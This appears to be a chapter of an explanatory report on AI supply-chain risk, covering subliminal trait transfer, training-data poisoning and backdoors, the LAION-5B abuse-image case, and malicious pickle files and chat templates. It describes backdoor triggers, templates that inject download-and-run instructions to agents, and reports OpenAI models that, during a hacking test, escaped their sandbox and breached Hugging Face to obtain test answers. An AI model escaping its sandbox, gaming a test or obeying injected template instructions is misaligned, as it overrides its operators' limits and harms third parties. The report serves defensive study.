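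Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend heavily on the model's standing instructions. A Qwen model that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Because the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, they concluded that it was an artefact of adapters.

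Two later papers contradict that conclusion, though full fine-tuning makes the effect much weaker. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. Students trained with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning. With far more data, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, in the very small model Pythia-160M.

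Tang and colleagues tested how much teacher and student need to share, using versions of Pythia that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Each student had matching controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
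| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of the chosen animal, in percentage points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, contrary to what the first results suggested, but it is then usually tiny. The signal can also be cruder than Cloud and colleagues thought. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect, while OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%.

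Dubiński and colleagues have passed on more serious traits than a fondness for owls between copies of the same model. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of prompts with men's. They made another teacher cheat at chess against a program that it could not beat fairly. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that did not cheat. The chess student learned from its teacher's next-token probabilities, but another student gained a skill from text alone. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on 11,000 unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at the task.

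The university group's chatbot is unlikely to have picked up traits through subliminal learning, because the commercial model that wrote half its training answers has a different base and the group used full fine-tuning. Ordinary prose can still carry traits between model families, even after a filter has removed the obvious signs. But Feng and colleagues note that careful readers can often find traces of them, so the group could detect many such traits by reading a sample of the answers.

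The hospital would take a bigger risk if it asked the chatbot to write practice replies and trained an adapter for the same chatbot on them, because teacher and student would share every weight and adapters transfer hidden traits most readily. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the penalty that keeps a child close to its parent also strengthened the transfer. The methods that best preserve a parent's known behaviour can therefore also transfer unintended traits from a related teacher.

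### What a test of the parent tells a user

A flaw found in the parent suggests what to test for in the derived model. If the company's base model turns out to have a backdoor with a known trigger, the hospital can try that trigger on its own model in a minute. If the parent is easy to jailbreak, the derived model probably is too, unless someone has since trained it to refuse.

The hospital can infer less from a good result, and how much less depends on how the parent was then modified. For an adapter, the parent's scores predict the child's fairly well. In Chen and colleagues' 16 cases, the typical change was no more than 0.04 on any test. The scores are probably also close for a 4-bit copy of a model this size, but the evidence comes from two groups of models and applies only if nobody has tampered with the parent. After full fine-tuning, a good injection score for the parent is almost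 no guide to the child's, because the median child was worse by 0.22. For a merge, the hospital needs the scores of all the parents, and even those give only a rough range.

A parent model can also pass a backdoor test because its backdoor may not work until the model is trained further. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor rarely worked right after the first training run, because the base model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear. It began to work after later training taught the model that format. Testing the base model more carefully in its original form would have missed the backdoor.

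The hospital can test its own file, whoever has the duty to retest a modified model. The three tests by Chen and colleagues have 15,420 cases in total, which the hospital's graphics card would finish in under nine hours at two seconds a reply. The university group could also use the control from *BadNets*. For another $10, it could fine-tune a different company's base model on the same 100,000 exchanges and give both chatbots the same tests. A weakness that appears in only one chatbot probably came from its parent model.

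None of these tests will find a backdoor unless a question contains the trigger. The French-speaking student answered in English whenever a prompt contained a man's name, so a tester who never typed a woman's name would have found nothing wrong.

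## Datasets as dependencies

The university group can read a good sample of its 100,000 exchanges before training on them. One person reading day and night would need about 70,000 years to get through the company's 15 trillion tokens, so the company has to trust the people and programs that collected and filtered the text.

### How a dataset comes together

The text in a dataset comes from people, most of whom wrote for human readers without thinking about model training. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, collects their work. Many open text datasets get their pages from the same non-profit, Common Crawl. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for the OLMo 3 models, and all of those in two other popular datasets,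 DCLM and FineWeb.

Filters then remove most of the pages. Graf and colleagues applied filters from Dolma 3 to pages with reader comments. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and blocked sites. Of those, 40.4% passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality check, which left 5.5% of the original pages. The language and quality checks use small trained models, so the dataset depends on those models in the same way that a chatbot depends on a model that graded its training data.

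Training labels depend on the annotators, their instructions and the rule for settling disagreements, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. If two doctors disagree about whether a headache is urgent, the rule determines which label the chatbot learns from. A dataset also depends on the settings of the software that collects it. If an engineer sets it to try an unresponsive site once instead of five times, slow sites drop out of the next dataset, even though nobody has changed the sources or the training code.

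Many datasets also contain older ones. Rahman and colleagues give the example of The Pile, a large text collection that includes Wikimedia pages, scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, and the earlier web dataset OpenWebText2. A developer who trains on The Pile depends on all of these sources and on whoever filtered each one.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the images from the original sites. Storing other people's images raises privacy and copyright problems, and it also takes a lot of space. LAION-5B lists more than five billion addresses, and the images at those addresses would fill several hundred terabytes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how changes to the web affect such lists.

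Researchers with an original 2018 copy of CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, downloaded the pictures again from the same web addresses in 2023. They found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million were byte-for-byte the same. Two teams can therefore train on "CC3M" and use largely different files.

Most changes are harmless, as when a site resizes its pictures. But when the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and put any picture at the old address. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified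 a picture of their choice 60% of the time. They looked for evidence of real attacks of this kind and found none.

The $60 price is now mostly of historical interest. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish a hash of each picture, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check pictures against these hashes. The check keeps substituted pictures out of training, but it can't recover the originals. Someone who used it on CC3M in 2023 would have thrown away 1.8 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

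A stored snapshot avoids this problem, though it also preserves whatever was on the page when it was taken. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when the site takes one of its regular snapshots stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who timed their edits well could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop them.

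### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl and filtered it for illegal content before publishing it. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

For the group's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in several ways. Thiel compared hashes with lists of known abuse images and used PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint that still matches after small changes to a picture. Thiel also used a classifier and searched for pictures similar to those already found, which turned up images that were not on any list. The researchers viewed none of the material.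 They reported matches to a US child-protection organization, and a Canadian one confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

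LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023 and urged everyone who held a copy to delete it or clean it. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. According to *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links for the cleaning, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with hashes of its own pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 to defend against tampering after the study by Carlini and colleagues. This allowed LAION to find the abuse images without anyone opening a link.

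The comparison produced 2,236 matches, and LAION removed them all. LAION calls this number a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only files on the lists. An ordinary hash misses resized copies, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. That should have caught some of the rest, but Cretu (2025) found that current detectors cannot remove every picture of a child from a dataset.

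### Why nobody could recall the models

Nobody could list all the image generators descended from LAION-5B, though some users of the dataset were easy to name. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Google had used LAION data for the first version of its image generator Imagen, and that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face eight months after the Stanford report.

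LAION distributed LAION-5B only as a list of links to pictures on millions of other websites. Those websites could not tell that a visitor was assembling the dataset. Other people had also made smaller datasets from LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues mention LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-5B's English part. Someone who trained on LAION-Aesthetics might never have named LAION-5B. Scanning a finished model could not reveal the dataset either, because a model does not load its training data when it runs.

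Finding every copy of Log4j was hard too, but an engineer who searched the right server could find the file. The repair was also simpler, because installing a fixed version removed the flaw. Re-LAION-5B took eight months to produce and did not change the models already trained on the old version.

When programmers fix a package, they normally show exactly which lines they changed. LAION could not do the same, because a list of the 2,236 removed links would have been a guide to abuse images. It instead told holders of the old dataset to delete everything missing from the new one. The missing entries also include tens of millions of harmless links, which hide the 2,236.

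The advance warning also went wrong. The Log4j maintainers had two weeks' private notice. LAION, by contrast, complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from Bloomberg a day before the report came out, even though the researchers had known about them for weeks or months.

### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

The abuse images got into LAION-5B by accident, but harmful examples can also be added to training data deliberately, often to plant a backdoor. This is called poisoning. Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. That made large models seem safe, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could insert.

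*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

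The backdoor was a simple one, meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested.

For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. At the older rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of documents needed probably stays nearly constant as models grow because clean text does little to weaken a backdoor and larger models learn from fewer examples.

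Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined how well the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The university group therefore can't protect its chatbot from a few bad exchanges by adding more good ones.

It is less clear whether 250 documents would be enough to poison the company's base model. The company trained it on about 1,900 tokens per weight, whereas the experiments used at most 40. Gibberish is also easy to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action would survive such training.

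| Planted behaviour | Size of model | Poisoned text | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, tested right after the first training run | 13 billion weights | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Worked reliably |
| Harmful action, tested after further clean training | 4 billion weights | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | Appeared in 1.4% of tests |
| The same | 4 billion weights | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Appeared in 20.0% of tests |

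In the last two rows, a test counts if the harmful action appeared at least once in 32 tries. Poisoned text had almost no effect on this harder behaviour in about the same amount that reliably produced gibberish. So the finding about 250 documents is good evidence that percentages are the wrong measure, but not that 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker wants. The last two rows also come from single training runs with the weaker of the study's two triggers.

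With the stronger trigger and 0.1% poisoned text, the backdoor appeared in 13.1% of tests for the model with 600 million weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, so the larger ones learned more from them or forgot less.

Graf and colleagues tested whether text that strangers post in public comment sections reaches training data. They simulated the posts on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing online. Of the pages they scanned, 3.4% had comments. The inserted text survived extraction on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived also passed the filters. The text therefore made it through on 0.13% of all pages scanned, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%).

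They also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The models picked up the preference, but fine-tuning on clean data removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The agent backdoor showed the opposite trend. The reason may be that a preference, like safety training, has no trigger to protect it from ordinary fine-tuning.

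When contamination is careless rather than targeted, the percentage of bad text still matters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models predict clean text when a share *ε* of their training text is bad. The damage roughly followed *C* × *ε*ᵃ, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the clean text therefore reduces the damage from junk, but may have no effect on a backdoor.

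### What developers write down

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet answering standard questions about who made the dataset, how they collected it, what it contains and what it is unsuitable for. LAION filled one in for LAION-5B and correctly warned of sexually explicit content. But a datasheet can include only what its writers know, and LAION did not know what its filters had missed.

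The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of these datasets, and that over half of the licences they did list were wrong. Errors like these carry over when someone combines several datasets and copies the licence from each dataset's page.

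Model makers often do not name their datasets. In their audit of popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, Chen and colleagues judged that 371 of 378 models ought to name a training dataset, and 285 of those (76.8%) did not. This figure may overstate the problem, because the 371 must include many quantized copies and merges, whose makers may have used no training data of their own. But only 11 of the 41 models labelled as fine-tunes, which do need training data, named a dataset, so the problem is about as bad as the overall figure suggests.

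A model card also needs more than a dataset's name to identify the training data. The pictures in CC3M change, so readers can't tell from "trained on CC3M" which ones the developer downloaded. The card would need a date and a hash of the files, or a link to a stored snapshot.

### Taking bad data out of a trained model

The sure way to remove the influence of bad data is to retrain the model without it, which is cheap for the university group but not for the company. Retraining also requires the rest of the data. Someone who trained on CC3M in 2018, kept no copy and wanted to retrain in 2023 could have recovered only a third of the original files.

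Machine unlearning is meant to avoid full retraining by changing the trained model directly. In one version, which gives an exact result, the developer prepares by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts before training, then trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one part contains bad data, the developer retrains only the model for that part, which takes a twentieth of the computation. This suits small classifiers better than chatbots, because a language model trained on a twentieth of the text is much worse.

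Large models therefore need approximate methods. A typical one trains the model to do worse on the unwanted examples while keeping its other answers the same. The developer then tests whether the unwanted knowledge is gone, but a model that passes may still have the knowledge and just not show it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. These methods change each weight only slightly, and rounding the weights can cancel the change. If the company used such a method on its base model, the hospital's 4-bit file could bring back much of what the company had tried to remove.

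Unlearning has also done badly against poisoning. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) reports that several practical methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a generous computing budget. In practice the task is harder, because the developer must first find the poisoned documents among several billion.

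A developer can train a model further on clean data without finding the bad documents. Souly and colleagues tried this on a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened over thousands of training steps, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the two 2026 studies, the brand preference mostly faded in the larger models, but the agent backdoor persisted. A developer might reasonably try clean training as a precaution, but can't assume that it has worked.

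Removing all 1,008 validated abuse images from LAION-5B might do little to stop image generators trained on it from producing new ones. A model that has learned from other pictures what children look like and what explicit images look like may be able to combine the two. Cretu tested a related remedy, removing pictures of children from the training data, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. When a small percentage of the pictures of children remained, users needed only a few more attempts to get the image. Removing the abuse images is still right for the sake of the children in them, but developers also need safeguards against what the model can produce.

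### Reasons for keeping data private

Better records would help with nearly all of these problems, but a developer can have good reasons not to publish its data. The university group's exchanges contain patients' questions, and removing names does not always hide who asked about a rare disease. The group's contract with the advice site may also forbid republication. A company may have spent millions choosing and cleaning text that a competitor could copy in a day. Publication can also create a security risk, because an attacker needs the published list to know which expired domains are worth buying.

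Thiel could check LAION-5B only because it was public. Other companies may have trained on similar pictures from the same websites, and outsiders have no way to find out. LAION makes this argument for open datasets, and the argument is sound, though LAION has an obvious interest in making it. The lack of reported abuse images in private datasets doesn't show that they are cleaner.

Developers can also disclose part of what they know. A company could hash every picture in its training data and let a child-protection organization compare the hashes with its own list, so neither side has to show the other any pictures. This works only for exact copies. It is also unsafe for short or predictable records, because anyone with a list of hashed names and birth dates could hash every likely combination and see which match.

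A list of sources reveals less and would have helped more with LAION-5B. If every developer had named the public datasets it used, including the source of any dataset taken from a larger one, people could have found most of the affected models by searching for "LAION-5B". The European Union now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

The university group could do the same without revealing any exchange. It could publish the name of the advice site, the dates of the posts it took, the name and version of the commercial model, the number of exchanges from each source, and a hash of the whole file. If the site later discovered that one of its doctors was an impostor, the hospital would know to ask whether that person's answers were among the 50,000.

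## Program code inside and around model files

Program code often comes with a model. It may be inside the model file, in another file in the same repository (the folder on Hugging Face that holds a model), or in the packages that load and run the model. This code can directly send the hospital's patient records to a stranger's server. Bad training data can make the hospital's chatbot write dangerous answers, but it can't send the records anywhere unless other software acts on those answers.

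### Data or program

Whether a file is data or a program depends partly on the software that opens it, and many model files are a mixture of the two. Weights are data, because the loading program only copies the numbers into memory for later arithmetic. For security purposes, a file is a program if its author can make the computer take actions of their choice, such as deleting a folder or sending a password to a server.

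The best-known format that mixes data with code is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a Python function. This lets pickle save almost anything, but it also lets the file's author choose which functions run on the computer that opens it. Those functions run while the file loads, before the model is used. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long saved weights with pickle, so many model files on Hugging Face are pickles.

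Code can also come from other files in the repository. A model's weights are useless without code to run the model's calculations, and a library such as Hugging Face's transformers includes that code only for common designs. The developer of an unusual model can add Python files to the repository for the library to download and run. To guard against abuse, the library stops and displays the file's name with a request to read it, and it continues only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option (Zaban and Shani, 2026, *FaceHugger*).

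A third kind of code is the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Most templates are written in a language called Jinja. A malicious Jinja template can reach the operating system unless it runs in a restricted environment, as it does in well-designed libraries. If the hospital's 4-bit file is in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models that people run on their own machines, it contains its own template. The security company JFrog knows of only one publicly reported flaw that lets a GGUF template run code when the model loads, and it affects only versions of the package llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72.

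But a template can do harm without escaping its restrictions. It controls the text the model receives, so its author can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. If the model only writes replies, the harm depends on what people do with them. If it is an agent that can run commands, one added instruction may be as dangerous as a malicious program.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

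Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to store weights without pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. Nothing in the format can call a function, so opening a file cannot run code unless the loading program has a bug. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also rejects any file with bytes that the header does not account for. This stops anyone from appending a hidden program after the weights. GGUF doesn't use pickle either, but the programs that run GGUF files ignore anything after the last table.

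Safetensors protects only the weights file. A safetensors model usually has its chat template in a separate text file, and any custom Python code is also stored separately, so a repository can hold a safe weights file next to a malicious script. The format also doesn't prevent backdoors in the weights themselves, because it stores poisoned values unchanged.

### Who uses models that scanners have flagged

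The security company Protect AI scans Hugging Face for unsafe models and publishes the results. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for users of the 16,977 models listed in Protect AI's database in January 2026. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for each model's exact name. They also collected models that name a flagged model as their parent, and searched the code of Spaces, the applications that people run on Hugging Face.

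| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages in 111 repositories |
| Parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned children with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

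The researchers follow one model, lxyuan/distilbert-student, through all four. It classifies text as positive or negative and has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run arbitrary code. It appears 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories, including the one for activepieces, an open-source automation tool that uses the model in its Hugging Face plug-in. Five repositories publish container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) that include it. It is also in 82 applications on Hugging Face, and 24 models have been fine-tuned from it.

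However, scanners flag files that could do something dangerous, and some of those files are harmless. The most frequently mentioned flagged model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test model that Hugging Face made for checking software. Nguyen and colleagues say that the scanner classed lxyuan/distilbert-student as malicious, but they don't say what its code does or identify anyone it harmed. They present their counts as possible exposure, since a model's name can appear in a program without anyone loading the model.

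The fine-tuning figures also need caution because a fine-tuned model does not normally inherit malicious code from its parent's pickle file. The code runs when someone opens the parent to fine-tune it, which endangers that person, but the software then saves the fine-tuned weights in a new file. That file contains the code only if the attacker also arranged for it to be copied. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, does nothing to the fine-tuner's computer but can pass to the fine-tuned model.

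Flagged models seem rarely to inherit their flags from a parent. In the study, only 57 (1.5%) of the 3,765 flagged models with a recorded parent had a parent that was also flagged. Models do inherit their parent's file format. Only four of the 24 children of lxyuan/distilbert-student use safetensors, while the others kept the older format. Several of those had pickle warnings, though most had never been scanned.

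### No sign of checks in the code

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and excluding test files. Their software graphed how the model's name moves through each file and found 195 distinct patterns that recur across projects. In the simplest, a developer passes the name straight to a loading function. In others, the developer stores the name in a variable first, passes it through a function of their own, or loads the model only under some condition.

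None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin, hash or contents. The conditions in them had other purposes, such as choosing between models or checking whether a copy was already on the disk. The method finds only common structures, so it could miss checks that only a few projects make. But the result is good evidence that projects do not normally check the models they load.

The researchers then checked whether developers load these models in ways that would trigger the flagged weakness. They found 554 relevant loading calls and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 272 cases the function had no option to block the code. In another 261 it had one, but the developer had left it out or turned it off. The remaining 20 involved weaknesses that take effect when the model runs.

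That overstates the danger for anyone with up-to-date software. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default refused pickle steps that call arbitrary functions, which blocks the usual kind of malicious pickle, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A developer who left the option out is therefore protected with a new version of PyTorch and exposed with an old one. Updating does not help the 48 calls where developers turned on trust_remote_code, because they explicitly allowed the repository's code to run.

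### LiteLLM, March 2026

Attackers can replace the software around a model file instead of using the file itself. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. On March 24, 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malicious versions searched the user's computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

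LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that attackers had already compromised. The attackers apparently used it to steal credentials and upload the packages straight to PyPI, so reading LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub would not have revealed the problem. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots spammed the public discussion of the attack.

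People who had pinned an earlier version, including users of LiteLLM's official container image, were safe. Others could get a malicious version without choosing to install LiteLLM, because another package they installed required it and accepted any version. Open version ranges helped JavaScript developers receive fixes quickly, but they also let in malicious releases like these.

### Hugging Face's diffusers library

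The safeguard against running a repository's custom code can also fail. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found that diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, could run such code even when the user had not turned on trust_remote_code, the setting that allows it. People install the library nearly 200,000 times a day.

The library checked for custom code before loading the model. The two steps used slightly different rules to recognize custom code, so a specially named file could pass the check and still run. The library also made separate requests to the hub for the configuration and for the rest of the repository. If the repository's owner changed the configuration between the two requests, the library checked one version and loaded another. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, but an attacker with a popular repository could repeatedly make brief changes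 and attack a few of the many people downloading it.

Zaban and Shani reported both flaws on March 19, 2026. Hugging Face released a corrected version on April 30, which makes the check when the code loads, and Zaban and Shani published their account on July 27. They also found a related flaw in transformers. After a user reads and approves a repository's code, the library might fetch a newer version, print a warning and run that version instead. Users can avoid this by requesting one exact revision of the repository.

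### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's servers through a malicious dataset. The servers process uploaded datasets, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this one exploited two weaknesses in that process to run code. One weakness involved a template in the dataset's configuration and is closely related to the chat-template problem. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

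Part of the attack shows how a data file can do damage without containing code. Files in HDF5, a common format for scientific data, can refer to data stored in other files. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, reports in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) that the intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files that referred to private files on Hugging Face's server. The server followed the references and returned the contents. The feature worked as designed, but its designers had not meant it for files from strangers.

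OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that several of its models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their usual safeguards. The models were trying to get the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI had cut off their internet access, except for a program that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet.

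The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models, datasets or applications. If they had, people who had recorded a file's hash before the attack could have noticed the change. New users could have compared the file only with the hash on the hub, which an intruder with enough access might also have changed.

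### Five bad repositories among 3.27 million

On November 26, 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious chat templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account called Mir2k had published two of them. Each file had a Windows program after the weights, in a part that the software running the model does not read, so the chatbot worked normally. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with ordinary templates, then replaced the templates on November 26. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program.

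The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack could succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Düzgün's title gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) objects that this figure counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün's text acknowledges, and that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 has the hidden program but not the template that prompts users to start it. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but an identical copy of one timdedid file was still available on Ollama, another site for models,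 where it had been downloaded 173 times.

### What the low rate shows

The five malicious repositories are about one in 650,000 of the 3.27 million on Hugging Face, a rate that is hard to reconcile with the usual warning that model hubs are full of malware. However, most of the 3.27 million contain no GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number that do at 226,310, so the rate among them is about one in 45,000. A person who picked a GGUF model at random would still be very unlikely to get one of the five.

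People don't choose models at random, though. All five repositories advertised models with their safety training removed, which users often have to get from strangers because the original developers don't offer them. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, presumably so that they would appear in early searches. The hospital's risk is lower if it looks for a medical chatbot from a known university than if it downloads whatever a new account has just uploaded.

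The scan also covered only what was online that day. ThreatRoundup reports that two days earlier, JFrog had discovered an AI agent uploading malicious models to Hugging Face. The first model contained code to steal credentials. During a test, this code ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, so they could not appear in Düzgün's count.

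Hugging Face had also removed a much more popular repository by then. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes this imitation of an OpenAI release, which recorded over 200,000 downloads before its removal in May. That is more than 80 times the total for the five GGUF repositories, although attackers have a reason to inflate the count to get onto the list of trending models. The malicious code was in an ordinary Python script beside the model, so a scan of templates and GGUF files would not have examined it.

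Other scans have produced very different totals because they look for different things. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, about 10,000 times Düzgün's figure, but that count includes files that are merely able to run code. *Canary*, an undated personal project, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. It may have found more than Düzgün because it also counts templates that secretly change what a model says, even if they contain no commands.

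Such templates are hard to judge automatically. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* considers a file that is sound except for a template that subtly influences the model's answers. If the hospital's template included a sentence telling the chatbot to treat chest pain in young patients as routine, a scanner would find no code, web address or command in that sentence. Anyone but a doctor might mistake it for real medical guidance.

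### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code that runs when weights load, and programs appended to the weights | Scripts and templates in other files, and backdoors in the weights |
| Scanning | Known malicious code and suspicious pickle steps | New or compressed code, very large files, later changes and misleading text |
| Stricter loading defaults | Most malicious pickles and custom code that nobody approved | Code that the user approves, flaws in the check and old software |
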